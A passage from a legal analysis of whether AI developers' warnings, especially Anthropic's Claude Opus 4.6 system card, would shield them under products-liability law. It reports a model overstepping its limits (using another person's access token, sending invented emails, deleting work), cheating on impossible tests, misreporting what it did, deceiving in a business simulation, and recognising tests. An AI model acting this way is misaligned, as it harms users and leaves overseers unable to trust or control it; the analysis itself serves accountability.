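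The officer could not use California's other test for a design defect, which looks at what ordinary consumers expect. The judges thought no reasonable consumer would expect a loaded, unlocked gun within a child's reach not to go off. If people come to expect AI agents to destroy data now and then, plaintiffs will find this test harder to meet. A developer would still have to justify selling a model that deletes things without asking.

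### Whether knowing that agents make mistakes is enough

Most people who use AI agents know that the agents make mistakes. A court would have to decide whether this is the relevant knowledge, and a case about a power drill suggests that it usually isn't.

Kevin Buckner, a maintenance worker with about 20 years of building and handyman experience, was given a powerful drill by his employer. Its detachable side handle was missing. The bit jammed, and the drill spun and badly injured his arm. Buckner had known that drills could jam and spin, and the jury found him a sophisticated user. The trial judge thought the jury was clearly wrong and ordered a new trial. In *Buckner v. Milwaukee Electric Tool Corporation* (2013), the California Court of Appeal upheld that order. Sophisticated users must know the basic hazard, how badly it can hurt them and how to avoid the injury, so far as the manufacturer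 knows these things itself. Buckner's experienced colleagues had not known that the drill was unsafe without its handle. Neither had the manufacturer's own expert witness, though the company's hazard analysis had identified the danger.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1244. Affirmative Defense* (2023), a model jury instruction, says judges may need to explain all of this to jurors. It also quotes a 2014 ruling that "speculation about a risk" does not amount to knowledge of it.

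A developer's best reply would be that engineers need no warning because they already know that an agent with access to live data may destroy it, that the loss can be severe, and that they should restrict the agent's access and keep backups. In 1982 a Californian court remarked that a company fitting out a truck did not need to be told that petrol catches fire. This argument seems strong for ordinary accidental deletion.

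It is much weaker for behaviour that engineers would not expect. Suppose a model tends to search the company's files for somebody else's password and use it when it lacks permission for a task. An engineer who expected mistakes might have limited the agent's own account, but that would not stop this behaviour. The deployer is then in the same position as Johns-Manville, which understood asbestos but may not have understood crocidolite. *Webb* and *Buckner* together suggest that a deployer must know about a propensity in enough detail to choose the right precaution. The deployer probably does not need to know the exact rate unless it would change that choice.

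*Buckner* makes the defence harder for careful developers to use, because the more a developer learns from its tests, the more its customers must know before the defence applies. A developer that avoids testing still has a duty to warn, however, because in California that duty also covers dangers a company could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available.

### When the model changes every few weeks

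The court in *Johnson* measured users' knowledge at the time of the injury, not when the product was made. The air-conditioning unit dated from 1965, and Johnson worked on it in 2002. This timing helps makers of durable machines, because the machine stays much the same while the trade learns more about it. An AI model may change every few weeks under the same product name, so what engineers learned about one version may be wrong a couple of months later.

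The developer can answer that it publishes a new system card with each major release, and that a professional who runs software on live systems should check what has changed. If a propensity persists across versions, engineers will learn about it, as technicians did with phosgene. Engineers also know that updates can change a model's behaviour, so a prudent deployer would test a new version before trusting it with anything important.

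The deployer has the better argument in the first weeks after an update. The defence covers dangers "generally known within the trade", and a finding that the developer published ten days ago is unlikely to qualify. Air-conditioning technicians had about 70 years to learn about phosgene. Researchers did not begin comparing the risks of different kinds of asbestos until the mid-1960s, decades after Johns-Manville learned that asbestos was harmful. A developer that has just changed its model should therefore expect to need a warning that actually reaches the deployer, because it cannot rely on the deployer's general expertise. If it told no one about the change, it has neither defence. A deployer that chose to switch when it could have kept the old version would get less sympathy than one that had no choice.

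The timing rule can also hurt deployers. Suppose a business installs an agent in January, the developer announces a newly discovered flaw in March, and engineers are widely discussing it by the time of an accident in September. Under the reasoning in *Johnson*, the business should have known what the trade knew in September, so it has to keep reading about the model for as long as the agent is running.

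### Banks, two-person firms and hobbyists

Johnson's certificate made it easy to class him as an expert, but no certificate distinguishes experts from amateurs among the people who deploy agents. In *Defining Sophistication*, an article on the defence after *Johnson*, Manning found the court's opinion ambiguous even for older products.

A bank's engineering team would probably count as sophisticated about permissions and backups. A two-person software firm is harder to classify. The agent's developer would argue that anyone who sells software claims to be competent with it, and that a developer cannot examine every customer. But the trial judge classed Buckner as a handyman even though he had told his supervisor that he was a certified electrician and plumber. He had no formal training in tool safety, and there was no evidence that people in his line of work commonly used such powerful drills.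 By the same reasoning, two people who have built websites for ten years may still be beginners with agents.

Hobbyists are very unlikely to qualify. Under *Johnson*, a maker's duties depend on what it can predict about its "anticipated user population", which the developer influences. A developer that advertises an agent to people who cannot program will struggle to argue that all its users understand database permissions.

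A California appeals court held in 2013 that an employer's sophistication does not automatically protect a supplier from claims by the employer's workers, who may know nothing of the danger. The same could apply to a bank clerk who uses an agent that the bank's engineers set up.

### Relying on the integrator

The developer cannot use the sophisticated user defence against the tenant poisoned by exhaust fumes, who never used the agent and had no training. It would need the sophisticated intermediary defence instead, and would have to show that it could rely on the integrator to warn the landlord, who set the agent's permissions.

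The developer has a reasonable case for leaving the warning to the integrator. The integrator deals with the landlord directly and knows that its software controls ventilation, while the developer may know neither fact. The integrator also has a legal duty to warn its customers, at least if its software counts as a product. Comment n allows suppliers to rely to some extent on others doing their duty, because life would otherwise be intolerable. In *DeVries*, Kavanaugh similarly thought that the maker of a finished product is often better placed to warn than the maker of a part.

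A related rule protects makers of component parts, who are generally not liable when a buyer builds a sound part into a product it does not suit. This would help a developer whose customer used a model built for summarising documents to run heavy machinery. It would help much less if the harm came from the model's own tendency to ignore limits, because the problem would then be in the part itself. Under the rule, basic raw materials such as sand cannot have a design defect, but a developer does design its model.

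The tenant's lawyer would first argue that the integrator has a financial reason to withhold the warning, because it wants to sell its agent as reliable. The court in *Webb* recognised that a manufacturer might hold back a warning that makes its product less attractive. It also said that a supplier cannot ignore known facts suggesting that warnings may not get through. A developer knows such a fact if it knows that the integrator advertises an agent that needs no supervision. Special Electric had no obvious way to put a label on Johns-Manville's pipe, but a developer can often build a warning into the model's behaviour.

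The developer would also have to prove that it actually relied on the integrator, and publishing a system card does not show this. A contract requiring the integrator to pass on particular findings would be good evidence, especially if the developer sometimes checked that it did. The more dangerous the use, the more checking a court is likely to expect. Reliance is harder to prove when the chain of companies is long, and the chain behind the PocketOS database deletion involved four. Each company may assume that the next one has read the card. Cantil-Sakauye feared that this kind of assumption would keep a warning from ever reaching the person who needed it.

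## The Claude Opus 4.6 system card: would it count as an adequate warning?

A developer that wants an integrator to pass on a warning must first write an adequate one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test case because it runs to about 212 pages and reports the model's over-eager behaviour in some detail. An engineer who reads it carefully will learn what the danger is, but will get much less help with avoiding it. A landlord would probably get very little from it.

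A court would ask whether the card warned of the accident that happened. Suppose the landlord's office uses an agent built on Opus 4.6 to operate its email program. The landlord tells it to forward an inspector's message about a boiler to a tenant. The inbox contains no such message, so the agent writes one saying that the boiler passed. The tenant relies on it, and fumes from the boiler poison her. Anthropic's testers had seen the model invent an email in much the same way.

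### What the model did when it got stuck

Opus 4.6 can operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. To find out what it does when it gets stuck, Anthropic altered test computers so that the model could not complete its task in the intended way. The testers also planted an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as a hidden route into a system or login details that would get the model past a locked page. Opus 4.6 took these shortcuts slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

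The testers then looked for other workarounds in the same tasks. They counted a model as over-eager if it got round the problem without asking for approval, in a way the user probably did not intend. Opus 4.6 did worse on this measure than earlier models. When the email it had to forward was missing, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. When it had to label an issue in a software repository that did not exist, it created the repository and then an issue to label. It frequently got past broken web pages by running its own code, despite instructions to use only the buttons and menus on the screen.

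The testers repeated the tasks with different system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer writes for a model. Some encouraged over-eager behaviour and others discouraged it. Unlike previous models, Opus 4.6 remained over-eager even when the prompt discouraged it. For a deployer this is probably the most important finding in the card, because adding a line to the prompt is the easiest precaution and the one most people would try first.

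Anthropic's own staff had similar trouble when they used late versions of the model for ordinary work. In one case the model lacked the login it needed to submit a code change, so it searched an internal system, found somebody else's access token (a kind of password for software), and used it. When one process seemed to be broken, the model shut down all of its user's processes on that system. It also erased a user's existing code changes. One of its workarounds involved a setting whose name ended in "OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED". An automated monitor that checked about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found occasional incidents of the same kind but nothing worse.

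### Reassurance about deleted data

Other passages are more reassuring. Anthropic built more than 100 realistic coding scenarios and had Opus 4.5 grade each result from 1 to 10 on qualities such as honesty and avoiding destructive actions. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on most of these qualities. It was more consistently cautious about overwriting colleagues' work, deleting jobs in bulk and wiping the volumes where software stores its data. It tended to check the situation before running a risky command, and it warned users when their instructions would destroy data. An extra instruction to check with the user made it noticeably safer.

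These findings are compatible with the ones about invented emails because they concern plainly dangerous commands in coding, while the emails were invented when the model was operating a screen and its task had become impossible. A model can be careful about commands everyone knows are destructive and still improvise badly when it is blocked. A careful reader would therefore conclude that Opus 4.6 is less likely than Opus 4.5 to destroy data in ordinary coding, that the risk rises when it gets stuck, and that written instructions help with coding but not with operating a screen.

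"Less likely" is also only a comparison between two models, so a deployer can't learn from it how likely either is to delete anything. The grades came from another Anthropic model, and the staff reports show that Opus 4.6 did sometimes destroy people's work. None of the tests seems to cover an agent that gets stuck while coding, finds a password that gives it more access and then uses it to delete something, which is what a deployer with valuable data might fear most. The card contains each of these pieces separately, so the reader has to put them together.

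Anthropic's summary of key findings puts the model's risky, unapproved actions and its lower rate of destructive ones in the same bullet point, so a hurried reader could easily come away reassured. If the model deleted a database, the plaintiff's lawyer would cite the lower rate to argue that the business had no reason to fear such an accident, while Anthropic's lawyer would cite the risky actions as a warning. When both sides can quote a warning in their favour, a jury usually decides whether it was adequate.

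### Whether the danger is specific

The card describes the scope of the danger well when the accident resembles the tests. Its passage about the missing email matches the boiler case almost exactly, including the made-up contents. An engineer who had read it could not easily claim not to know that the agent might send something false.

The system card does less well at conveying how serious the harm could be. The drug cases require a warning to do this, and Anthropic's examples are mostly mild, such as an unwanted repository or a message posted in the wrong place. Readers would not naturally think of an injured tenant. The developer is right that it cannot list every email someone might rely on, but it could have said in one sentence that the model may send false information to people who will act on it.

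The staff incidents in the card may also have been too mild to alert a deployer worried about its data. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* traces further incidents to the same over-eagerness, including an attempt to alter a live production database. That example would have meant more to most businesses than the ones in the card.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic often calls the behaviour "overly agentic", which may sound to a customer like slightly too much of a good quality. Machine learning researchers know what the term means, and a software engineer may, but a property manager probably would not.

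The card's evidence on deception is less clear, because its measurements disagree. In conversations that users had rated or automated filters had flagged, Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much of its work it had finished more often than Opus 4.5 did. It did so less often in a test that replayed old conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic says it has not fully validated the method. It states more firmly that the model sometimes misreports what a tool returned, for instance by giving the correct answer to a sum when the tool had returned a wrong one. A deployer should conclude that the agent's own account is not sufficient evidence of what it did.

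### Whether the card gives numbers

Anthropic gives exact figures for many dangers. On impossible coding problems, for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in some way 50% of the time, and 23% of the time when instructed not to. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 55% and 35%. The card reports some of the results on hostile instructions hidden in web pages to a hundredth of a percentage point. However, the rates of over-eagerness when the model works through a computer screen appear only in a chart, and the text describes the behaviour only as frequent.

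The adequacy criteria do not require a percentage, so the lack of one would probably not make the card inadequate by itself. But it does make the warning harder to use. If an agent handles 1,000 requests a day, one in a hundred is impossible, and the model improvises in half of those, it will take five unapproved actions a day, which would worry most offices. If the model improvises in only 2% of impossible tasks, it will take one every five days. The deployer can estimate how many of its requests are impossible, but it needs the developer's figure for how often the model improvises to calculate how many unapproved actions to expect.

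Even exact figures would have limits, and Anthropic admits several. Its automated safety audits used around 100,000 model queries, far fewer than the model receives in full use, so they will inevitably miss some rare failures. The main scores are averages, which cannot distinguish rare, severe failures from frequent, minor ones, though an appendix separates the two. The model can also often recognise a test. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, showed it pairs of conversations, it identified the test 80% of the time. Anthropic thinks this makes the model behave modestly better in the audits than in real use, especially when someone asks for help with something harmful. It is unclear whether this also affects over-eagerness.

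These admissions help Anthropic on the whole, because a company that explains the weaknesses of its tests is less easily accused of overselling them. They also make it harder for a deployer to argue that the test results amounted to a promise of safety.

### Where and when a deployer would see it

The Claude Opus 4.6 system card mentions over-eager behaviour in the abstract on page 2, the introduction on page 8 and the key findings on page 91, before giving the full account on pages 102 and 103. A lawyer would be exaggerating to call this a warning hidden in the middle of a huge PDF.

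The early mentions are much softer than the later ones. In the abstract, Anthropic says that none of the increases in bad behaviour affected its decision to release the model. In the introduction, it writes that none of the issues "rise to concerning levels" and that the overall safety profile is very good. On page 103, the sentence about the model ignoring its instructions begins with "Concerningly". Somebody who stopped at page 8 would have learned that the model sometimes takes risky actions without permission, but not that telling it to stop may fail, which is first mentioned on page 91.

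The softer tone is understandable because the card exists largely to justify the release. For that purpose, a problem is serious if it suggests that the model might help to build weapons or sabotage research, and inventing an email is minor by comparison. A product warning has to reflect how serious a problem can be for the customer, and a false email about a boiler can be catastrophic.

Anthropic published the card when it launched the model, so any business could have read it before switching. The doctors in Sterling Drug did not have that chance. The changelog in the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records four rounds of corrections up to 6 March, some of which changed a test score by a tenth of a point, but none concerns over-eagerness. A plaintiff could argue that a company able to correct a score from 70.7% to 70.6% could also have added what it was learning about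 unapproved actions.

### What the card tells deployers to do

Under the reasoning in *Buckner*, the power drill case, a user has to know how to avoid an injury as well as what might cause it. The card is weakest on how to avoid harm. Its passage on over-eager computer use offers no advice. In the summary, Anthropic says that prompting helps with some of the problem in coding and that it has changed Claude Code to reduce it. For computer use, the reader learns only that prompting, the obvious remedy, doesn't work. An experienced engineer will infer that the software has to restrict the agent's access or make a person approve its actions, but other readers may not.

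The omission stands out because Anthropic does give advice about other dangers. One example comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The instructions told the model that only its bank balance counted and that it should do what it takes to maximise profits. Opus 4.6 earned a record score, but it also proposed price-fixing to competitors, lied to suppliers, and promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then leaned towards not paying it in its reasoning. Anthropic was not certain that the instructions had caused this, but it cautioned developers to take more care than before when prompting Opus 4.6 to focus entirely on one narrow measure of success.

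That advice is the part of the card that best fits the landlord who told an agent to cut the energy bill. If he had also written that nothing else mattered, a jury might well hold it against him that Anthropic had advised against this kind of prompt. The advice is still rather thin, because it does not explain what a more careful prompt would look like, and its examples are about dishonesty in business, so a reader might not connect them with a ventilation fan.

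The card gives a firmer warning about a much rarer problem. In tests where an organisation was hiding serious wrongdoing, such as contaminating a public water supply, the model occasionally leaked documents to regulators or journalists. Anthropic recommends against using the model where it has powerful tools and might see what looks like evidence of such wrongdoing. This is a proper warning because it tells deployers to avoid a combination of circumstances they can recognise. A similar sentence about agents that can send email would have answered much of the boiler tenant's complaint.

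Anthropic gives more practical advice outside the card, in *Prompting best practices*, its guide for people who build on its models. It warns there that without guidance Opus 4.6 might delete files, overwrite shared code or post to outside services, and it provides a paragraph to paste into the prompt that tells the model to ask before doing anything destructive or hard to reverse. Kuware's *Claude prompting best practices* (2026), a copy of the guide from March, contains both the warning and the paragraph. So within a few weeks of the launch, a developer could find both in one place while writing a prompt.

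Each document leaves out something the other contains. The guide's warning does not mention that instructions failed to reduce over-eagerness when the model operated a computer through its screen. The card reports this failure but includes no remedy. A landlord's integrator who had read only the guide could paste in its paragraph and believe the problem was solved. A court would probably let Anthropic rely on both documents, since warnings can come in more than one form.

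Anthropic has since written a fuller warning for agents that handle payments, in a section of the guide that was not in the March copy. The section gives wording for the prompt, explains that this wording guides the model but does not enforce anything, and tells deployers to have a person approve every use of a tool that can move money. It also covers payment tools with a built-in approval step. The February card would be much easier to defend if it had treated computer use this way.

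### Whether the marketing agrees with the card

A sales campaign can undo a good warning, as the California Supreme Court accepted in the antibiotic case. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.6*, praises the model for planning carefully and handling ambiguous problems with better judgement. It reports that early customers liked the model's tendency to work "autonomously without hand-holding", and it ranks the model as a leader in operating computers, the setting in which over-eagerness got worse. In the safety section, Anthropic writes that the gains in intelligence "do not come at the cost of safety" and cites a low rate of misbehaviour, but does not mention unapproved actions.

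None of this is false. The card supports the claim about low overall rates, and the announcement refers readers to the card for details. The announcement is also much milder than the antibiotic campaign, which the court thought might have persuaded doctors to disregard a known danger. The better criticism is that the announcement, which far more people will have read, presents unsupervised work only as a benefit, while the card reports it as both a benefit and a hazard.

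Anthropic's *Best practices* page for Claude Code similarly tells users that they can watch the agent, redirect it or "step away entirely" while it works, though it also warns of a learning curve. A deployer whose agent caused serious harm while unattended would certainly quote this. It would be weaker evidence in the boiler case, because the page is about coding, where prompts and Anthropic's own changes had reduced the problem.

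Anthropic's prompting guide suggests telling the model to be "as persistent and autonomous as possible" and never to stop a task early, so that it doesn't wrap up too soon when it is running out of working memory. That purpose is narrow and sensible, but a deployer who pastes this into a prompt is encouraging persistence in a model whose known fault is persisting too much. The guide does not mention this conflict.

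### The same card for an engineer and a landlord

On this evidence, the card would probably be an adequate warning to a software company deciding whether to let Opus 4.6 operate a screen. Its engineers would understand the terms, see that prompts were not enough, and know how to build an approval step. Anthropic would have a weaker case if the same company lost data through a coding agent, because the card reported that the model was getting more careful about avoiding such losses.

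The landlord probably didn't open the card. If he had, he would have had to read through hundreds of paragraphs on biological weapons, tests of whether the model might sabotage research, and the model's welfare to work out which pages concerned his office. Anthropic could argue that the integrator should have warned him, but that argument would be stronger if Anthropic had given the integrator a short, plain warning to pass on.

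In a real case, the court would need evidence of whether anyone had read the card. The landlord's lawyer might ask for the integrator's emails and Anthropic's records of what it sent to customers. A record that someone clicked an acceptance box would show very little about what they had understood.

### How other developers' documents compare

Anthropic could point out that most of the industry discloses less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the information publicly available by the end of 2025 on 30 widely used agents. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The makers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no public information on testing by outsiders. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight categories.

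Only four of the 30 agents had a system card of their own: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and Claude Code. The others had at best a card for the underlying model. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and the rules its maker builds around the model, so the landlord cannot learn from a card for Opus 4.6 how it will behave inside his software. Staufer and colleagues found the largest gaps among agents for businesses, where 66% of the safety information was missing, and makers of tools for building agents often left the safeguards to their customers.

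The survey covers only public information, so a company may have given its customers more in private, and most of the companies did not reply when asked to check the entries. A filled category also shows only that some information exists, not that a deployer could use it. Doing better than competitors does not make a warning adequate, because warnings across a whole industry can be inadequate.

OpenAI's cards have been shorter than Anthropic's. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) puts the GPT-5 card of August 2025 at about 60 pages and the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in 2026, at 31. A deployer is more likely to find the relevant passage in a shorter card, provided the card includes it.

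Two of the same researchers collected every claim in the GPT-5 card about what the system could do or which threats OpenAI had reduced, and a third expert helped to settle disagreements. They found 74 claims and inferred 22 requirements that these seemed intended to meet. None required an agent to stay within its instructions. The evidence was very uneven, with 29 claims about chemical and biological weapons and only one about fairness, which was a benchmark score with no definition of fairness.

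Khuu and colleagues also found much of the safety language vague. One requirement amounted to a promise of future research on emotional dependence, which nobody could check. Under nine of the 22 requirements, the model only has to match or beat earlier models, for example by deceiving people less often. A deployer who never used the earlier model learns little from that. Anthropic's assurance about destructive actions has the same weakness. The study covers a single card, and the researchers inferred the requirements themselves, so another team might have drawn up a different list. For a court, the study mainly shows that developers write these documents to show that they have managed their risks, so readers have to work out from those assurances what could go wrong.

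### What a better warning might look like

A plaintiff's lawyer would probably show the jury a better warning and ask why the developer had not written it. For Opus 4.6, it could be as short as this, with Anthropic's own measurements in place of X and Y:

> If Claude Opus 4.6 cannot finish a task on a computer the way you asked, it may find another way without asking you. In our tests it sometimes sent emails containing made-up information. It acted without approval in X% of the tasks we had made impossible, and in Y% when we had told it not to. Your instructions will not reliably stop this. Before you give it access, set up your software so that a person must approve every message, payment, deletion and change to shared records. Use an account that can open only what the task requires, and remove any saved passwords. Keep a backup that the agent cannot reach. If you cannot do this, do not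 use it for work that could injure people or cost them money.

Anthropic could show this warning when a customer first lets the model operate a computer, and could require integrators to show it to their own customers. Its facts all come from the card or from measurements Anthropic already had, so it would have taken very little work to write. The larger cost would be lost sales, because some customers would choose a competitor with a vaguer warning rather than approve every message.

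Anthropic could also fairly object that over-eagerness is one problem among dozens. If each got its own box, customers would soon click through them all, which is what the judges in the refrigerant case feared. The company would have to choose a few, and unapproved actions deserve a place because the deployer can do so much about them.

Even this warning would never reach the tenant. A rule in the payments section of Anthropic's guide might help her. Under this rule, the model should not send a message in a person's name unless that person has approved it or the message states that an assistant wrote it. A tenant who saw that statement under the boiler email might have telephoned the inspector. The landlord's software could add the statement automatically, so that it would appear even if the model failed to follow its instructions.

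## Machines sold with a warning in place of a guard

Suppose Anthropic had shown every customer an ideal warning about Opus 4.6. The tenant who relied on the false boiler email could not object to the warning's wording, but she could still argue that Anthropic should have built a model that asked before it acted. Makers of trucks, tyres and factory machines have often answered such claims by pointing to a warning. Most American courts treat the warning as one piece of evidence about whether the product was safe enough, so even a very clear one may not protect the maker from liability.

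### A refuse truck that worked as intended

In October 1970 Leslie Uloth, a labourer for the town of Amesbury, Massachusetts, filled in for a sick colleague on a refuse truck. The crew rode on a step at the back, just below the opening where they threw in the rubbish. When somebody pulled a lever, a blade swept the rubbish into the truck and met the edge of the opening like scissors closing. Uloth pulled the lever and lit a cigarette. Then he heard the engine get louder, thought the truck was about to move off and jumped onto the step. He lost his balance, and the blade cut off his foot.

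The jury found that the two companies responsible for the truck had been careless in its design but not in their warnings. The companies appealed, arguing that the truck had worked exactly as intended, that the danger was obvious and that a designer's main duty is to warn. Justice Abrams (1978), in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp*, accepted none of these arguments as a complete defence. She reasoned that if working as intended were enough, a designer who left out a guard would be better off than one who fitted a guard that failed. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend an agent merely by showing that it had finished the task.

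Abrams doubted that warnings do much for people in Uloth's position. A warning about an obvious danger adds nothing, and a worker may have to choose between using the machine and losing the job. A warning also can't stop a person from acting on instinct or forgetting for a moment. A designer can foresee these problems and build in protection. She concluded that a designer who could prevent serious injury with a slight change cannot escape liability just by warning. The injured person must show that the change was available and would not have cost too much or interfered too much with the machine's performance. Massachusetts still uses this rule, and its model jury instructions, *Products Liability Claims* (2025), cite *Uloth* for it.

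An office worker whose employer requires her to use an AI agent is in much the same position as Uloth. If the agent asks her to approve its actions and she has approved 200 harmless ones in a row, she may well approve the next without reading it. Abrams's reasons apply less well to the business, which chose the agent freely and had time to consider the choice.

A business that knew the danger may also lose its own claim. Under the Massachusetts instructions, a plaintiff recovers nothing on a warranty claim, the state's version of strict liability, if the maker proves that the plaintiff actually knew the product was defective and dangerous, unreasonably used it anyway and was hurt as a result. A system card that nobody at the business had read would not establish this knowledge. The defence would not help the maker against the tenant, who never used the agent.

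### The exploding tyre

The American Law Institute's 1965 Restatement favoured makers. It allowed a seller to assume that people would read and obey a warning, and a product that was safe for those who did was not defective. The Institute dropped this approach in the Restatement (Third). Comment l to section 2 says that a maker should remove a risk through design when it reasonably can, and that a warning is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". The Restatement illustrates this with a worker who loses a foot in a garbage truck with large red warnings on both sides, an accident almost identical to Uloth's.

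The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule to a very clear warning in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel rim. He had assumed that the sizes matched because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim. A red and yellow label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, told people never to mount it on a 16.5-inch rim, because it could explode, or lean over it while inflating it. Martinez was leaning over the tyre when it exploded.

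Martinez and his family did not criticise the label. Their expert testified that a stronger wire in the part of the tyre that grips the rim would have prevented the explosion. The technology had been widely available since 1975, and a competitor had used the stronger wire in similar tyres since 1977. Goodrich, the maker, adopted it in some of its tyres in 1991, a year after making the one that injured Martinez.

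The court upheld the jury's finding that the tyre was defective. The majority allowed jurors to consider the label, as well as evidence that few people had reported such accidents with labelled tyres. The dissenting judges thought the label made the tyre reasonably safe as a matter of law, so no jury should have decided the question. An AI developer has a lot of money at stake in this disagreement, because a good enough warning could end a design case early on the dissenters' view, while on the majority's view the developer has to defend its design at trial.

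### Two arguments against relying on warnings

The Restatement's notes cite legal scholar Howard Latin's *Good Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994). The paper draws on research about how people think to argue that warnings should only supplement a design that is already reasonably safe. Even a good warning fails if people never read it, forget it or don't realise that it applies to them. Martinez didn't realise that the warning applied to him because he thought he had the right size of rim.

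Adding warnings can make this worse. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on whether warnings can cure a dangerous design, reports that people tend to disregard warnings in manuals, partly because there are so many and some are obvious. Every heating pad comes with advice not to lie on it, yet many people wrongly assume that lying on one is safe. Users of AI agents have a further reason to discount a warning, because an agent that has done a hundred tasks well seems reliable.

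James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the Restatement (Third), came to distrust warnings for a different reason. In *Doctrinal Collapse in Products Liability* (1990), they criticised claims for failure to warn as an "empty shell". A plaintiff can nearly always think of another sentence the maker should have printed, and it is hard for the maker to argue that printing it was impractical. Many courts then presume that the plaintiff would have obeyed the added warning. Henderson and Twerski wanted courts to drop this presumption and examine whether a better warning would have prevented the injury. The law review article *Inadequate Product Warnings* notes that many plaintiffs would be unable to prove that it would have.

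Latin was worried about injured people, and Henderson and Twerski about weak lawsuits, but their arguments support the same conclusion. If people often disregard good warnings, then a good warning protects them poorly, and a missing one is less likely to have caused the accident. It is therefore more useful for a court to ask whether the maker should have built a safer product.

### Weighing the risk against the cost of avoiding it

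Courts commonly answer that question with a risk-utility test, which compares a design's dangers with its benefits and the cost of making it safer. Open Casebook's *Product Liability* reproduces *Soule v. General Motors*, a 1994 case in which the California Supreme Court set out the main factors. Jurors may consider how serious the danger was, how likely it was to occur, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users. The Massachusetts instructions also include the product's warnings and what consumers expected.

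An invented example shows how the test might apply to an agent. Suppose the agent destroys data worth $200,000 in one of every 20,000 tasks, an expected loss of $10 a task. The developer could warn its customers, which costs almost nothing and prevents a fifth of the losses. Or it could make the agent ask for confirmation before deleting anything, which prevents 95% of the losses but takes up staff time worth 50 cents a task.

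| Precaution | Expected loss per task | Cost of the precaution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| Warning | $8.00 | about $0 | $8.00 |
| Confirmation step | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Both | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.90 |

The last row assumes that the confirmation step also prevents 95% of the losses that remain after the warning. For a developer that has already warned its customers, adding the step costs 50 cents a task and saves $7.60. A jury would want a very good reason for leaving the step out. The warning is still worth having, since it saves another ten cents a task even with the step in place.

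The answer changes if the data is worth only $2,000, as it might be for a hobbyist. The expected loss falls to 10 cents a task, and the warning reduces it to 8 cents. The confirmation step would cut it to half a cent but would cost 50 cents, so the warning alone is the better choice. With the other figures unchanged, the step is worth adding when the data is worth more than about $13,000. The developer often doesn't know what a customer's data is worth, so it has a good argument for letting customers turn the step off.

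A real jury would have to debate each of these numbers and ask whether the alternative was safer overall. General Motors defended a wheel bracket in *Soule* partly by arguing that Ford's version was not distinctly safer in every kind of collision. Similarly, an agent that refused to delete anything would never lose a customer's records, but it might leave malicious code in place.

### When the customer removes the guard

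In 1993, a grocery store's meat grinder caught the hand of Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old recent immigrant to the United States who had worked there for a week. He lost the hand and part of his forearm. Hobart, the manufacturer, had fixed a guard over the grinder's opening with three rivets. The guard stayed in place for more than 30 years, until the store removed it a few weeks before the accident.

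Liriano could not sue over the grinder's design, because New York does not hold a maker liable when someone else makes a safe product dangerous by substantially altering it. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals still allowed a claim that Hobart had failed to warn about using the grinder without its guard. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, then upheld the jury's verdict for Liriano in its own *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* decision.

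Hobart had argued that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous. The federal judges replied that a warning can also tell people about a safer way to do the job. They compared such a warning to a road sign that points drivers to a detour around a steep hill, which is useful even if drivers can see the hill. Liriano might have known that the grinder could hurt him without knowing that a guard existed and that he could ask for one. Similarly, most engineers know that an AI agent can delete data, but some may not know which setting would stop it.

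The New York judges also considered what the injured worker knew, not what his employer knew. The California appeals court took a similar approach in 2013, when it refused to assume that workers had their employer's expertise.

The jury put 95% of the responsibility on the store and 5% on Hobart, and a second jury put a third of the total fault on Liriano himself. Hobart's share therefore came to only about 3% of the loss. In their article *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M and a lawyer in private practice, objected even to that. They pointed out that Liriano could not read English and that the grinder had originally carried a different warning label, which had since disappeared. The court had nonetheless presumed that a new label would have helped, leaving Hobart to produce evidence that it would not. Their objection is strong on these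 facts, but it would be weaker in a case against an AI developer, which can show a message on the screen in the user's own language just before the agent acts.

A deployer who turns off an agent's requests for approval has done roughly what the grocery store did. Developers could also cite a more recent case, in which a butcher's apprentice lost an arm in a grinder after his co-workers had removed the guard to work faster. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* reports that in 2024 the same federal court upheld the dismissal of his claims, including his failure-to-warn claim.

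However, the grocery store had to break three rivets, while a deployer may only need to untick a box the developer provided. New York does hold makers liable if they purposely build a product to work without its safety feature. An agent that comes with an off switch for its approval step fits this exception better than it fits the general rule. The developer's best reply would be that turning the step off is sensible for some work, such as a hobbyist's, and that it clearly explained when to leave the step on.

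A maker can also face trial over a badly designed guard. In 2014 New York's highest court considered a machine for digging post holes whose owner had taken off a plastic safety shield. New York Appellate Digest's *A Third-Party's Removal of a Safety Device Did Not Require Summary Judgment* (2014) explains that the manufacturer could not win before trial, because there was evidence that the owner had removed the shield for being defective. The software equivalent would be an agent that asks for approval so often that no one can work with it. Users who keep the confirmation step on may approve everything without looking. With the original figures in the worked example, the step has to prevent more than a quarter of the losses to do better than a warning, and it might not prevent that many if people routinely click through it.

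### Whether the developer could have built a safer model

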